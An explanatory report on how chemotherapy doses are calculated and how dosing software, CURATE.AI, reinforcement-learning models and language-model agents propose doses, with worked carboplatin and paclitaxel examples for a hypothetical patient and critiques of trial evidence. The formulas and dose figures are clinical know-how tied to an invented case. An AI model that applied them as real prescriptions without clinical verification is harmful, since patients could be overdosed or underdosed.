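# AI recommendations for chemotherapy dosing: confidence scores, clinical checks and accountability

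## How a chemotherapy dose is set

Chemotherapy is the treatment of cancer with drugs that kill dividing cells or stop them from dividing. Patients receive it as a regimen, a set of drugs, doses and timings that usually repeats every few weeks. Hospitals have long used software to calculate the doses. Newer systems use language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. They can read a patient's record, propose a regimen and a dose, and attach a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the proposal is to be right. A clinician then accepts, changes or rejects the proposal, and someone has to be accountable if the patient is harmed.

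A confidence score for a chemotherapy dose means little without some agreement on what the right dose is. Much of the answer comes from formulas that use a patient's height, weight, age and a blood result to calculate a dose in milligrams. But blood results go out of date, there are competing formulas, and oncologists (cancer doctors) still disagree about the right dose in some cases.

### Too much and too little

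Doctors give most of the classic cell-killing drugs near the highest dose that patients can tolerate (Lees, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimates among patients with cancer*). The drugs also attack healthy cells that divide quickly, above all in the bone marrow. Too high a dose leaves the patient short of platelets, which stop bleeding, or of neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria. A patient with too few neutrophils can die of an infection.

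Carboplatin, a platinum drug for ovarian, lung and several other cancers, shows how narrow the margin between an effective dose and a toxic one can be. Pharmacologists express exposure to it as an AUC, the "area under the curve" of drug concentration in the blood over time. A Japanese guideline, *Clinical questions and good practice statements of clinical practice guidelines*, describes an analysis of women with ovarian cancer in which the effect on the tumour nearly levelled off at an AUC of 5 to 7, while damage to platelets kept rising at higher exposures.

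Underdosing is harder to detect than overdosing. An overdose shows up in the blood counts within weeks, whereas an underdose looks like a well-tolerated treatment and may lead to a relapse years later. Gurney (2002), in *How to calculate the dose of chemotherapy*, argued that 30% or more of patients on standard regimens may get too little drug without anyone noticing. He estimated that this causes a relative reduction in survival of almost 20% among women who have chemotherapy after surgery for breast cancer. That loss is as large as the whole benefit of such chemotherapy in women whose cancer has not reached the lymph nodes. In advanced testicular cancer, he estimated that underdosing may lower the cure rate by as much as 10%. He calculated these figures from other people's trials, assuming that a patient whose blood counts barely fall has had too little drug, and he had limited evidence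 for that assumption.

Underdosing matters most where a cure is possible. *Attitudes and practice patterns for maintaining relative dose intensity of chemotherapy* describes a much-cited 1990 study of 95 patients with an aggressive lymphoma. Five-year survival was 80% among those who received more than the median share of their planned dose and 32% among those who received less. *The effect of reduced RDI of chemotherapy on the outcome* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a retrospective study of 293 women with breast cancer, found better overall survival in those who received at least 85% of the planned amount per unit of time. Neither study assigned doses at random. Frail patients tend to receive less drug and also to die sooner, so the survival gaps probably overstate the effect of lower doses.

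A trial in early seminoma, a testicular cancer that doctors nearly always cure, comes closer to a fair test. In *Randomized trial of carboplatin versus radiotherapy for stage I seminoma* (2011), patients in the carboplatin arm had a single infusion, and the protocol reduced the dose by 10% if the hospital had used a less exact kidney test. After five years, 96.1% of those on the full dose were free of relapse, compared with 92.6% of those on the reduced dose (P = .08, so chance could explain the difference). The review *Treatment options in stage I seminoma* describes the difference as a near doubling of the relapse rate. *Testicular seminoma clinical stage 1*, a study of routine care, notes that other researchers have since questioned the effect.

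Not every dose reduction does harm. In *Real-world outcomes following adjuvant chemotherapy for resected pancreatic cancer*, patients who finished all their cycles at a reduced dose lived about as long as those who finished at full dose, a median of 27.5 months against 28.5. Patients who stopped early did worse. A modest reduction that keeps someone on treatment may do little harm in one cancer but risk the cure in another, so the dose has to depend partly on the aim of treatment.

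### From regimen to milligrams

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with ovarian cancer weighs 60 kg and is 165 cm tall. Her oncologist chooses carboplatin with paclitaxel, a drug that blocks cell division, based on the type and stage of the cancer, the aim of treatment, any earlier drugs and her general health. This regimen specifies paclitaxel at 175 mg per square metre of body surface over three hours, and carboplatin at a target AUC of 5.

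Nobody measures a patient's skin. Body surface area (BSA) comes from height and weight, most simply by the Mosteller formula:

BSA (m²) = √(height in cm × weight in kg ÷ 3600)

For her that is √(165 × 60 ÷ 3600), or 1.66 m², and 175 × 1.66 gives 290 mg of paclitaxel.

Carboplatin needs another route because the kidneys remove most of it. Two women of the same size can clear it at very different speeds. The Calvert formula therefore starts from the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood, in mL/min:

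Dose (mg) = target AUC × (GFR + 25)

The 25 accounts for drug that leaves the body by other routes. The result is the total dose in milligrams and is not scaled for BSA.

The difficulty lies in the GFR. To measure it properly, a hospital injects a tracer and takes timed blood samples, which costs money and time. Most clinics estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear, and *Pharmacokinetic Study of Carboplatin Using Various Overweight-Correcting Dosing Algorithms and Biomarkers* describes the Cockcroft-Gault formula as the usual choice:

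Clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), × 0.85 for a woman

Three weeks ago the patient's creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL, which gives a clearance of 55 mL/min and, for a target AUC of 5, a carboplatin dose of 400 mg. Today it is 1.4 mg/dL, which gives a clearance of 35.4 mL/min and a dose of 302 mg. Anyone who works from the old result will order about a third too much. At today's clearance, 400 mg would produce an AUC of about 6.6, and Lees and colleagues count anything above 6 as an overdose when the target is 5.

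The error is easy to miss because 400 mg is an ordinary dose for a woman of her size, and a colleague who repeats the calculation with the old creatinine will also get 400 mg. Verification, the check of an order before the patient receives the drug, catches the error only if the checker also looks for a newer blood result.

Even 302 mg may be too high, because Cockcroft-Gault is reliable only when creatinine is steady. If the kidneys fail quickly, creatinine takes days to climb to its new level, and until then the formula overestimates clearance. This patient's creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.4, and two results cannot show whether it is still rising. GlobalRPH's *Carboplatin AUC Calculator* (2017) includes a field for whether creatinine is "currently stable", and for this patient the entry should be no. A careful oncologist would repeat the test and look for a cause, such as dehydration or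 a blocked ureter, before setting the dose.

An international consensus guideline, ADDIKD, covers her situation fairly closely. *Integrating International Consensus Guidelines for Anticancer Drug Dosing in Kidney Dysfunction (ADDIKD)* (Sandhu, Adattini and colleagues, 2025) sets out its advice on carboplatin, which is to recalculate the dose when kidney function changes by more than 20% (hers has fallen by 36%) and to prefer a measured GFR when the aim is cure or the estimated GFR is 45 or lower. The guideline also warns against lowering the target AUC to compensate for poor kidney function, which Calvert's formula already takes into account. Lowering her target to 4 would adjust for it twice and reduce her dose to 242 mg.

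### Caps and reductions

The formulas are also unreliable when creatinine is very low. They then give a very high estimated clearance and a very large dose, so many hospitals cap the clearance at 125 mL/min. This limits the dose to 750 mg for a target AUC of 5. The cap is built into the regimens in Ireland's national cancer prescribing system (HSE, *CARBOplatin Dosing Formulae available in NCIS Med*, 2022).

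Blood counts have to recover before each new cycle. Pfizer's *carboplatin injection Dosage and Administration* sets minimums of 2,000 neutrophils and 100,000 platelets per cubic millimetre. For paclitaxel, Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* sets the neutrophil minimum at 1,500. If a patient on both drugs has a neutrophil count of 1,700, she meets the minimum for paclitaxel but not for carboplatin, and somebody has to decide whether the cycle goes ahead.

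The next dose also depends on how low the patient's blood counts fell after the last cycle. According to the carboplatin label reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Carboplatin (carboplatin)*, the next dose drops to 75% of the previous one if platelets fell below 50,000 or neutrophils below 500, and can rise to 125% if both stayed high. Paclitaxel is cut by 20% after a week or more of severe neutropenia (too few neutrophils), or after severe nerve damage in the hands and feet. For the invented patient, that cut would reduce the dose from 290 mg to 232 mg.

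Liver function affects the dose of paclitaxel more than kidney function does. Pfizer recommends lowering the first dose, when infused over three hours, from 175 to 135 mg/m² if bilirubin, a pigment that the liver clears, is more than 1.25 times the upper limit of normal. It recommends 90 mg/m² if bilirubin is more than twice the limit, and advises against the drug if it is more than five times the limit.

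For fluorouracil, which is not in her regimen, the critical input is genetic. An enzyme called DPD breaks down more than 80% of the drug, and some people inherit variants of its gene, DPYD, that leave them with little or none of the enzyme, so a standard dose can kill them. European and British regulators have advised testing since 2020, according to a timeline from the oncology association NCODA (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did so later, and its *Safety labeling update for capecitabine and fluorouracil (5-FU)* alerts doctors to the new label wording for fluorouracil and for capecitabine, a tablet that the body turns into fluorouracil. The ASCO Post's *FDA Provides Safety Labeling Update for Capecitabine and Fluorouracil* reports that doctors should test before the first dose unless treatment cannot wait, avoid both drugs in complete deficiency, and individualise the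 dose in partial deficiency, where the clinician must decide the amount.

### Where experts disagree

How to account for kidney function is the most disputed technical question, because several methods have respectable backing. ADDIKD recommends an equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), adjusted for the patient's BSA, over Cockcroft-Gault. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that many prescribing systems still use Cockcroft-Gault by default. The carboplatin label keeps an older alternative to Calvert: 250 mg/m² for a clearance of 41 to 59 mL/min and 200 mg/m² for 16 to 40 mL/min. Each method gives a different carboplatin dose for the invented patient.

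| Method | Creatinine 0.9 mg/dL | Creatinine 1.4 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Calvert with Cockcroft-Gault | 400 mg | 302 mg |
| Calvert with CKD-EPI (2009 version), adjusted for BSA | 435 mg | 307 mg |
| Label dose by BSA and kidney band | 415 mg | 332 mg |

The formulas differ by about 10% on either day. For her, at least, using the outdated creatinine causes a much larger error than the choice of formula.

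*New Model for Estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate in Patients With Cancer* (Janowitz, Williams and colleagues, 2017) compared GFR estimates with tracer measurements. Cockcroft-Gault put the carboplatin dose off by more than 20% in 25.5% of patients, compared with 18.6% for BSA-adjusted CKD-EPI and 14.2% for the paper's own model. The new model also gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true GFR with a stated probability. Lees and colleagues studied 1,611 Swedish patients and found that creatinine-based equations would overdose 10–20% of them. Equations that also use cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, reduced such overdoses by a factor of three to four. Errors in individual patients can be much larger. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes an elderly, obese patient with little muscle whose Cockcroft-Gault dose was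 46.1% above the dose based on measured GFR.

Measuring every patient's GFR would not fully settle how to dose carboplatin. The trials that established the drug in practice, listed by Janowitz and colleagues, used tracers, the Cockcroft-Gault or Jelliffe estimates, or urine collections. In a trial that relied on rough estimates, patients given a target AUC of 5 did not receive exactly 5. A clinic that uses the same target but measures GFR more accurately is therefore giving a slightly different treatment.

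Clinics also differ in how they handle very low creatinine, which can mean either excellent kidneys or that illness has wasted the muscles that produce creatinine. Some replace any result below a floor, such as 0.7 mg/dL, with the floor itself, while others use the measured result. In the interview *Current Dilemmas in Carboplatin Dosing*, the Chicago pharmacologist Mark Ratain spoke of "marked uncertainty" about the correct formula and warned that newer laboratory methods give even lower readings for low values, which raises the dose. If the invented patient had a creatinine of 0.5 mg/dL, her dose would be 621 mg without the floor and 479 mg with it. The cap at 125 mL/min would not reduce the higher dose, because her estimated clearance would be only 99 mL/min.

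BSA itself has critics. Oncologists adopted it partly because it helped them convert animal doses to human doses, according to *Not All Body Surface Area Formulas Are the Same* (Faisal, Tang and colleagues, 2016). At least five formulas for it are in clinical use. The most common, published by Du Bois and Du Bois in 1916, is based on plaster moulds of nine people, according to *The Average Body Surface Area of Adult Cancer Patients in the UK*. This formula also gives 1.66 m² for the invented patient. Gurney raised a more serious problem than the choice of formula. People differ four- to tenfold in how fast they clear these drugs, he argued, and body size explains little of that difference. He proposed a few fixed doses for low, normal and high clearance, and questioned the benefit of giving 305 mg of paclitaxel rather than 300 mg. His plan required testing drug clearance before treatment,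 but he had no such test for most drugs. Faisal and colleagues attribute the continued use of BSA mostly to the lack of a better alternative.

The approved doses may themselves be too high. KFF Health News' *How Much of a Cancer Drug Is Too Much* reports on doctors and patients who press for lower ones. Indian oncologists have used as little as a twelfth of the labelled dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy, and their patients lived longer than patients on older chemotherapy. No trial there compared the lower dose with the standard one, and the manufacturer maintains that lower doses harm patients. These arguments mainly concern immunotherapy and targeted drugs, and they do not easily apply to carboplatin or paclitaxel, where Gurney's concern was underdosing.

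The dispute affects what counts as a mistake. Kathy Miller, a breast cancer specialist at Indiana University, routinely starts patients with metastatic disease on 400 mg a day of the targeted drug Kisqali, although the label recommends 600 mg. Her dose would count as an error in a test of dosing software that used the label as the answer key.

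## Dosing software based on rules, drug models and the patient's own responses

The simplest dosing programs apply the formulas and limits described above. More advanced ones adjust the dose using the patient's blood levels or tumour markers, and some experimental ones learn how to dose by treating simulated tumours. In all of them, a clinician has already chosen the drugs, and the software deals only with how much to give or when.

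### Fixed rules

An electronic prescribing system stores each regimen as a template. When the oncologist selects carboplatin and paclitaxel, the program takes the patient's height, weight, age and creatinine from her record, applies the formulas and any dose cap, and displays each dose in milligrams. The same inputs always give the same dose, and a pharmacist can repeat every step with a calculator.

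Such a program fails when an input is wrong or when nobody has written a rule for the situation. If it takes the invented patient's three-week-old creatinine result from the record, it will recommend 400 mg of carboplatin instead of 302 mg, even though its arithmetic is correct. A rule that rejects old results would prevent this error, but someone has to anticipate the problem and set the age limit.

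A Finnish tool has such a rule. *Development of a Comprehensive Decision Support Tool for Chemotherapy-Cycle Prescribing* (Iivanainen, Arokoski and colleagues, 2025) describes software that advises whether a planned cycle should go ahead but does not calculate the dose. It collects laboratory results and a symptom questionnaire that the patient fills in online, and compares both with limits set by the hospital. If everything is within the limits, the result is green and a nurse orders the drugs. If a blood result is outside the limits, the result is red and the nurse postpones the cycle. Yellow means a person has to review the case, because the patient reports a symptom of at least moderate severity or because data are missing or more than three days old. With only her old creatinine on file, the invented patient would have got yellow. Whether today's 1.4 mg/dL would change that to red depends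 on the hospital's limit.

During the study, 43 patients with colorectal cancer had 339 cycles, of which the tool marked 145 green, 83 yellow and 111 red. Patients had completed the questionnaire in time for only 77% of cycles. Some went home with an infusion pump and had a second appointment each cycle to remove it, which led the scheduling module to send the questionnaire at the wrong time. Iivanainen and colleagues report no false recommendations, which presumably means that the program applied its rules as written. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the rules made treatment safer.

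### Drug models corrected by blood levels

A formula gives the same dose to any two patients with the same measurements, even if one clears the drug twice as fast. Bayesian dosing tries to correct for this. It starts from a population model, which predicts how a typical patient of a given size and age will clear the drug, and then adjusts the prediction after a blood test measures this patient's drug level.

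Busulfan, which destroys the bone marrow before a stem cell transplant, suits the method well. Too much can injure the liver, and too little can let the transplant fail or the disease return. Patients receive it over several days, so clinicians can use blood samples taken after the first dose to adjust the later ones.

Suppose a model predicts that a patient will clear busulfan at 10 litres an hour (the numbers here are illustrative). For a daily exposure of 20 mg·h/L, the first dose is 20 × 10, or 200 mg. Blood samples then suggest a clearance of only 7 litres an hour. The program does not simply switch to 7, because laboratory measurements and recorded sampling times contain errors. It takes a weighted average of the two figures on a logarithmic scale:

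ln(new estimate) = (1 − w) × ln(predicted) + w × ln(measured)

w = ω² ÷ (ω² + σ²)

Here ω is how widely patients differ from the model's prediction, and σ is the measurement error. If patients differ by about 30% and the measurement is off by about 20%, w is 0.69. The new estimate is 7.8 litres an hour, and the next dose drops to 156 mg. A noisier blood test would get less weight and leave the dose closer to 200 mg. The calculation also produces a range around the 7.8 estimate, which can serve as a measure of confidence.

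Working programs fit several quantities at once to a series of blood levels, but they weigh prediction against measurement in the same way. *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* describes the last step as reverse engineering: the model predicts the patient's response to a dose, and the software works back from the desired response to the dose that gives it.

The method depends on accurate timing. If a nurse draws a sample six hours after the dose but records it as four, the drug will seem to have left the body faster than it did, and the next dose will be too high. The population model can also be wrong for the patient, for example if it is based on data from adults and the patient is a child. No drug level is available before the first dose, so for the invented patient's first carboplatin infusion, a Bayesian program would have to estimate clearance from creatinine.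 An outdated creatinine result would distort that estimate, much as it does in the Calvert formula.

A more basic limitation is that someone else chooses the exposure the program aims for. *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)* (Tan, Teo and colleagues, 2021) argues that reaching a given exposure does not guarantee an effect on the tumour, because patients respond so differently. It proposes ignoring drug levels and adjusting the dose according to the tumour's response.

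### A curve for one patient

CURATE.AI, developed at the National University of Singapore, works from the doses that one patient has received and a marker of her disease after each dose. In most of the chemotherapy work the marker is a protein that the tumour releases into the blood, such as CEA or CA125. The program uses no data from other patients and no theory of how the drug works. It assumes only that a quadratic curve can describe the relation between dose and response:

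change in marker = a + b × dose + c × dose²

The developers first found this relation using neural networks trained on laboratory experiments. The program now used in the clinic only fits the curve, which is closer to school algebra than to most of what people now call AI.

The curve has three unknown numbers, a, b and c, so the program needs marker results from at least three different doses. Each chemotherapy cycle supplies one dose and one marker result, so calibration takes about nine weeks with three-week cycles. A straight line would need only two doses, and *AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact* includes a straight-line version for a blood thinner. But when the aim is to push a tumour marker as low as possible, a sloping line will always put the best dose at the top or bottom of the permitted range.

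In an invented example, a patient takes 100%, 80% and 60% of the standard dose in three successive cycles, and her marker falls by 10%, 16% and 14%. The curve through those points is lowest at 75% of the standard dose, so the program recommends that dose. The full dose may have lowered her marker least because side effects made her skip tablets, or the difference may be chance. If her marker had fallen by 17% instead of 10% on the full dose, the program would have recommended 100%.

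One blood result can therefore move the recommendation by a quarter of the standard dose. A quadratic always fits three points exactly, so the fit cannot show how noisy the results are, and only later cycles can test the curve. The order of the doses also matters, because if the tumour grows resistant during calibration, the program will attribute the weaker response to whichever dose came last.

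Calibration can also fail when a patient's dose varies too little. In *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (Sumner, Motani and colleagues, 2026), only three of the 18 patients recruited got past calibration, mainly because doctors had little reason to change the others' doses. For one man with high blood pressure, the program recommended either 7.5 or 10 mg of amlodipine using data from the same clinic visits, depending on whether the researchers entered his systolic or his mean pressure.

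CURATE.AI would not suit the invented patient well. Oncologists usually plan about six cycles of carboplatin and paclitaxel, so calibration would take up half of her treatment, some of it at doses chosen to estimate her dose-response curve. The program also doesn't take creatinine as an input. It relies on a doctor to set the permitted dose range, and if her oncologist had based the upper limit on the old blood result, it could recommend up to 400 mg.

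### The PRECISE trial

The main test of CURATE.AI in chemotherapy is PRECISE, a trial that ran at two Singapore hospitals from August 2020 to September 2022. Its results appeared in *npj Precision Oncology* in 2025. The ten patients had advanced, incurable solid tumours and were being treated to relieve symptoms and improve quality of life. All took capecitabine, one alone, six with oxaliplatin and three with irinotecan. CURATE.AI adjusted only the capecitabine dose, once per cycle. The trial had no control group.

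NUS Medicine's announcement, *Right patient, right dose, right time* (2025), reports that doctors accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses and that doses were about 20% lower on average, though both results are weaker than they appear.

The acceptance rate covers only the decisions for which doctors had a recommendation to consider. *PRECISE CURATE.AI*, an interim abstract by Blasiak, Truong and colleagues (2022), reports all 40 dosing decisions made up to January 2022. Doctors considered a recommendation in 27 of them and accepted it in 26. They made the other 13 without the program, sometimes because the patient had joined the trial too soon before the first dose and sometimes because the medical circumstances were too complex. The program therefore determined 65% of the doses, and it was not used in some of the difficult decisions where a doctor might most want help. NUS Medicine's announcement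 does not give the total number of decisions in the finished trial.

Even a complete count would not show that the doses were good, because the doctors saw only doses that they had, in effect, already declared acceptable. Under the protocol published by Tan and colleagues, every recommendation had to be between 50% and 100% of the standard dose, and a doctor could narrow that range for each patient. After a severe side effect not involving the blood, the next recommendation had to be lower. If no dose met these conditions, the program gave no recommendation and the doctor decided as usual.

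Only three doctors took part, all of them investigators in the trial. Borfitz (2025), in *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions*, reports that the researchers think acceptance may have been high partly because the doctors helped choose the data and the limits. Doctors can also accept a dose simply because a computer proposed it. Commercial interests are a further reason to want an independent test. According to the protocol, three of its authors are inventors on related patents, and two of them own shares in a company that has licensed AI-based drug development technology.

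The 20% reduction has a similar problem, because much of it may reflect the design of the trial. Doses were capped at 100% of the standard dose, so the average could only stay the same or fall. Calibration lowers the average because it requires three different doses, and at most one of them can be the full dose. A patient who takes 100%, 80% and 60% during calibration averages 20% below standard before the program recommends any dose from a curve. The nine patients who had finished by January 2022 completed 3.9 cycles on average, about one more than the minimum of three needed for calibration.

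The comparison also makes the program look better than it would against ordinary care. The protocol measures the reduction against a projected standard dose, which is the full amount multiplied by the number of cycles. In ordinary care, many patients do not stay on the full amount of capecitabine, which is partly why Tan and colleagues chose the drug. *Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient* (Blasiak, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient in the trial's second group, an 80-year-old man with a rare blood cancer who took ibrutinib, a targeted drug, for two years. His recommended dose differed by 22.3% from the projected standard, but by only 11.6% from a standard adjusted to what he could tolerate.

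His doctors accepted 22 of the 23 recommendations they considered, but from the fourteenth cycle most of these matched the adjusted standard dose, so the program was adding little. The team also decided which results to feed into it, and excluded three cycles of data from his curve after he caught COVID-19. At two years his disease marker was 11.4% below its starting level, which counted only as stable disease, though his anaemia had improved and he remained independent. Nobody can tell from one patient whether a different dose would have worked better.

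A trial that could show benefit would randomly assign patients to CURATE.AI or ordinary dosing and compare tumour growth, side effects and survival. No such trial in chemotherapy appears to have reported results. In 2025 Dean Ho, who leads the program's development, told Borfitz that randomised trials were among the next steps. The registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *PRECISE CURATE.AI Pilot Clinical Trial* still describes a single-group study with 20 planned participants, meant to prepare for a larger randomised trial.

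The closest randomised evidence is for a different drug, tacrolimus, which prevents rejection of a transplanted organ. Doctors aim for a target level of it in the blood. In *Tacrolimus dosing in liver transplant recipients using phenotypic personalized medicine*, Khong, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomised 62 patients to ordinary dosing or to a method related to CURATE.AI. With the software, patients were far from the target level on 24.2% of days, compared with 38.4% under ordinary dosing (P = .029). Six patients in each group had a rejection episode.

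This is a real improvement in control of the drug, but it supports CURATE.AI's curve less than it might seem to. The patients' condition changed too quickly after surgery for a three-day calibration, so the researchers dropped the quadratic and used simple proportion:

next dose = today's dose × (desired level ÷ today's level)

The trial therefore tested a rule that a nurse could apply by hand. It also had a target that a laboratory can measure every morning, whereas a tumour marker is a slower and indirect sign of whether chemotherapy is working. *From prediction to practice* mentions another tacrolimus trial, AIIM, that was due to start soon, but it too will provide little evidence about chemotherapy.

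### Learning on simulated patients

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after each action and, over thousands of attempts, comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total. In cancer treatment, the reward goes up when the tumour responds and down when the patient has side effects. Letting a program learn this way on real patients would be unethical, so researchers mostly use simulated patients or past records, as *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* explains.

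Kidane, Motayed and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a tumour made up of 21 groups of cells, ranging from highly sensitive to highly resistant. At each step the program receives the size of every group and chooses a dose between 0 and 3 arbitrary units. In simplified form, the reward for a short interval dt is:

reward = −(β × tumour burden + γ × dose) × dt

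Any tumour left at the end adds a further penalty. Because tumour size and drug use both count against the program, it scores best by keeping the tumour small with as little drug as possible. The weights β and γ set the trade-off between the two. The paper sets their base values at 400 and 4,000, in line with earlier modelling studies.

The choice of γ, the weight given to toxicity, has a large effect on the dose. In the mathematical solution that Kidane and colleagues use as a benchmark, the best dose at any moment is √(Ψ ÷ γ) − 1, within the permitted range, where Ψ reflects how much good the drug can still do against the tumour. If Ψ ÷ γ is 9, the dose is 2 units. If γ is four times as large and Ψ is unchanged, the dose falls to 0.5 units, even though the tumour and the drug are the same. A young patient with a good chance of cure and a frail patient who wants to stay out of hospital would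 need different weights, and training cannot determine them.

The formula also measures toxicity only by the amount of drug. A given quantity counts the same whether the patient receives it in a short burst or over several months, although her bone marrow would react very differently. Some studies use better measures. Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021), in *Reinforcement learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*, gave their program periodic readings of bone marrow density. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, a study of the drug givinostat for a blood cancer, added penalties for severe toxicity. Researchers still have to choose which harms to count and how heavily to weigh them.

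Kidane and colleagues tested two versions of their program on 100 virtual patients. The version that could choose any dose shrank tumours by 84.1% on average. The version restricted to seven fixed dose levels shrank them by 82.8%, but the total amount of drug it gave varied less from patient to patient. The simulation is useful for comparing the two versions, and a method that failed even this test would not deserve a clinical trial. But the virtual patients differed by at most 10% in how fast their tumours grew and how sensitive they were to the drug, while Gurney put the real differences in drug clearance at four- to tenfold. The program also had a complete count of the 21 groups of cells, and Kidane and colleagues acknowledge that doctors have only sparse and noisy measurements.

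The same equations also generated both the training data and the test patients. If those equations misdescribe how tumours become resistant, the program will learn the error and still score well in testing. Fitting the equations to a real person would reduce this risk, but Eastman and colleagues say that validating such a fit is often prohibitively difficult. A simulation also cannot reveal a side effect that its designers left out. Kidane and colleagues' simulation does not model the kidneys, so a rise in creatinine like the invented patient's would not change the dose.

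## How language-model agents reach a regimen and a dose, and how often they are wrong

All the programs described so far start from a regimen that a doctor has already chosen. A language model can also help to choose the regimen, because it can read the clinic letters, pathology reports and scan reports that provide much of what an oncologist knows about a patient. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can use tools, such as a record search or a calculator. It requests a piece of information, adds the result to its working text, and repeats this until it has enough information to write a recommendation.

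Software that chooses cancer treatments is older than these agents. In the 2010s IBM sold Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatment options for each patient. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had helped train it. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe. According to the documents, its training had relied on a few invented cases instead of real patients' records. IBM later stopped selling it. Tests of newer systems still often use invented cases.

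### From record to recommendation

Suppose an oncologist asks an agent to plan the first cycle for the hypothetical 70-year-old woman with ovarian cancer. Her creatinine has risen from 0.9 to 1.4 mg/dL in three weeks, which lowers her carboplatin dose from 400 mg to 302 mg.

The agent begins by searching her record, and the usual error is to stop too early. The old creatinine result of 0.9 probably appears several times, in the laboratory table, the letter from her last clinic visit, and any summary a colleague has copied from that letter. The new result of 1.4 appears once, among this morning's blood tests. An agent that searches only letters and notes will find a creatinine value and have no sign that a newer one exists. It can therefore pick up the old value before it has considered any medical question.

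Next the agent has to establish the diagnosis and stage. The typical error is to take an early statement as final. If a letter from before the patient's operation gives the cancer as stage II and the later pathology report gives it as stage III, both stay in the record, and the agent may pick the wrong one. That could change the choice of drugs and the aim of treatment.

The agent then looks up guidelines, in most designs through retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the guidelines into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. This works only if the collection contains the right guideline, and the typical error is to use one that is out of date or from another country.

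Web search only partly solves that problem. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß et al., 2026) reports a test from August 2025 in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high used web search to update a German lymphoma guideline from 2021. The official revision came out two months later with 30 substantive changes, of which the models had predicted 36.7% and 40%. They also presented drugs with American or Japanese approval as standard treatment in Germany, and OpenAI's model cited 12 studies that do not exist. But predicting what a committee will decide is harder than looking up a current guideline. When the researchers named a single trial and asked for its details, the best models were up to 99.2% accurate.

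Once it has the guideline, the agent matches the patient to a regimen. Common errors are recommending a drug too early in the course of the disease or recommending one that is no longer on the market. Carboplatin with paclitaxel is such a familiar treatment for ovarian cancer that an agent is unlikely to make a mistake at this step.

The calculation needs her height, weight, age and creatinine. An agent can extract the wrong value, the wrong unit or a value from the wrong day. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models handle medical calculations, gives "yesterday's creatinine" as an example of such an error. The agent can make this error during extraction, by choosing the older of two results, or earlier, if its search found only the old one.

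The arithmetic offers further ways to go wrong. Each slip below would change her carboplatin dose, with a target AUC of 5 throughout.

| Slip | Carboplatin dose |
|---|---|
| None (today's creatinine, Cockcroft-Gault, Calvert) | 302 mg |
| Using the three-week-old creatinine | 400 mg |
| Leaving out the factor of 0.85 for women | 333 mg |
| Multiplying the result by BSA | 501 mg |
| Leaving out the 25 in the Calvert formula | 177 mg |
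| Reading a creatinine of 124 µmol/L (the same as 1.4 mg/dL) as 124 mg/dL | 127 mg |

A pharmacist would probably question 127 mg, but 333 mg and 400 mg are ordinary doses. A reliable calculator rules out mistakes in the formulas. It can also catch the wrong unit if it rejects impossible values, but it cannot catch the old creatinine result, because 0.9 is a normal value.

After the calculation, the agent adjusts for toxicity. The patient has not yet had chemotherapy, so the agent has no earlier side effects to consider, but her neutrophil and platelet counts still have to be high enough. A likely error at this step is lowering her target AUC because of her kidney function, which the Calvert formula already includes.

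The last step is to write the recommendation, and the typical error here is to leave out information a checker would need. "Carboplatin 400 mg, target AUC 5, clearance 55 mL/min" looks complete, and the numbers agree with one another, but without the date of the blood test a checker can't tell that the clearance was calculated from an outdated result.

Small error rates add up over several steps. If each of the eight steps goes right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all eight go right in only 66% of cases (0.95⁸). Real errors are often not independent. For example, the old creatinine value makes the estimated clearance too high and hides the recent rise in creatinine.

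### Current designs

A group in Heidelberg and Dresden built the most fully described oncology agent on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025, *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*). The agent receives a one-page patient description and a list of questions. It can use tools that describe scans, outline tumours, predict mutations from microscope slides, and search the web or a database of cancer mutations. It then searches about 6,800 medical documents, including guidelines from American, European and German cancer societies, and writes an answer with citations. In one case it outlined a tumour on two scans from different dates and used a calculator to find that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14.

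Four doctors graded the agent's work on 20 simulated patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system. The agent's answers included 87.2% of the points the doctors expected, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without tools. Part of that difference arose because GPT-4 without tools could not open the scans to measure tumours. Of 245 statements in the agent's answers, 223 were correct, 16 were wrong and 6 were potentially harmful.

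The doctors graded individual statements, about 12 per patient, although the paper's abstract reports correct conclusions in 91.0% of "cases". The six harmful statements could all concern one of the 20 patients or be spread across six. For someone deciding whether to trust a treatment plan, the share of patients affected matters more, and it could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

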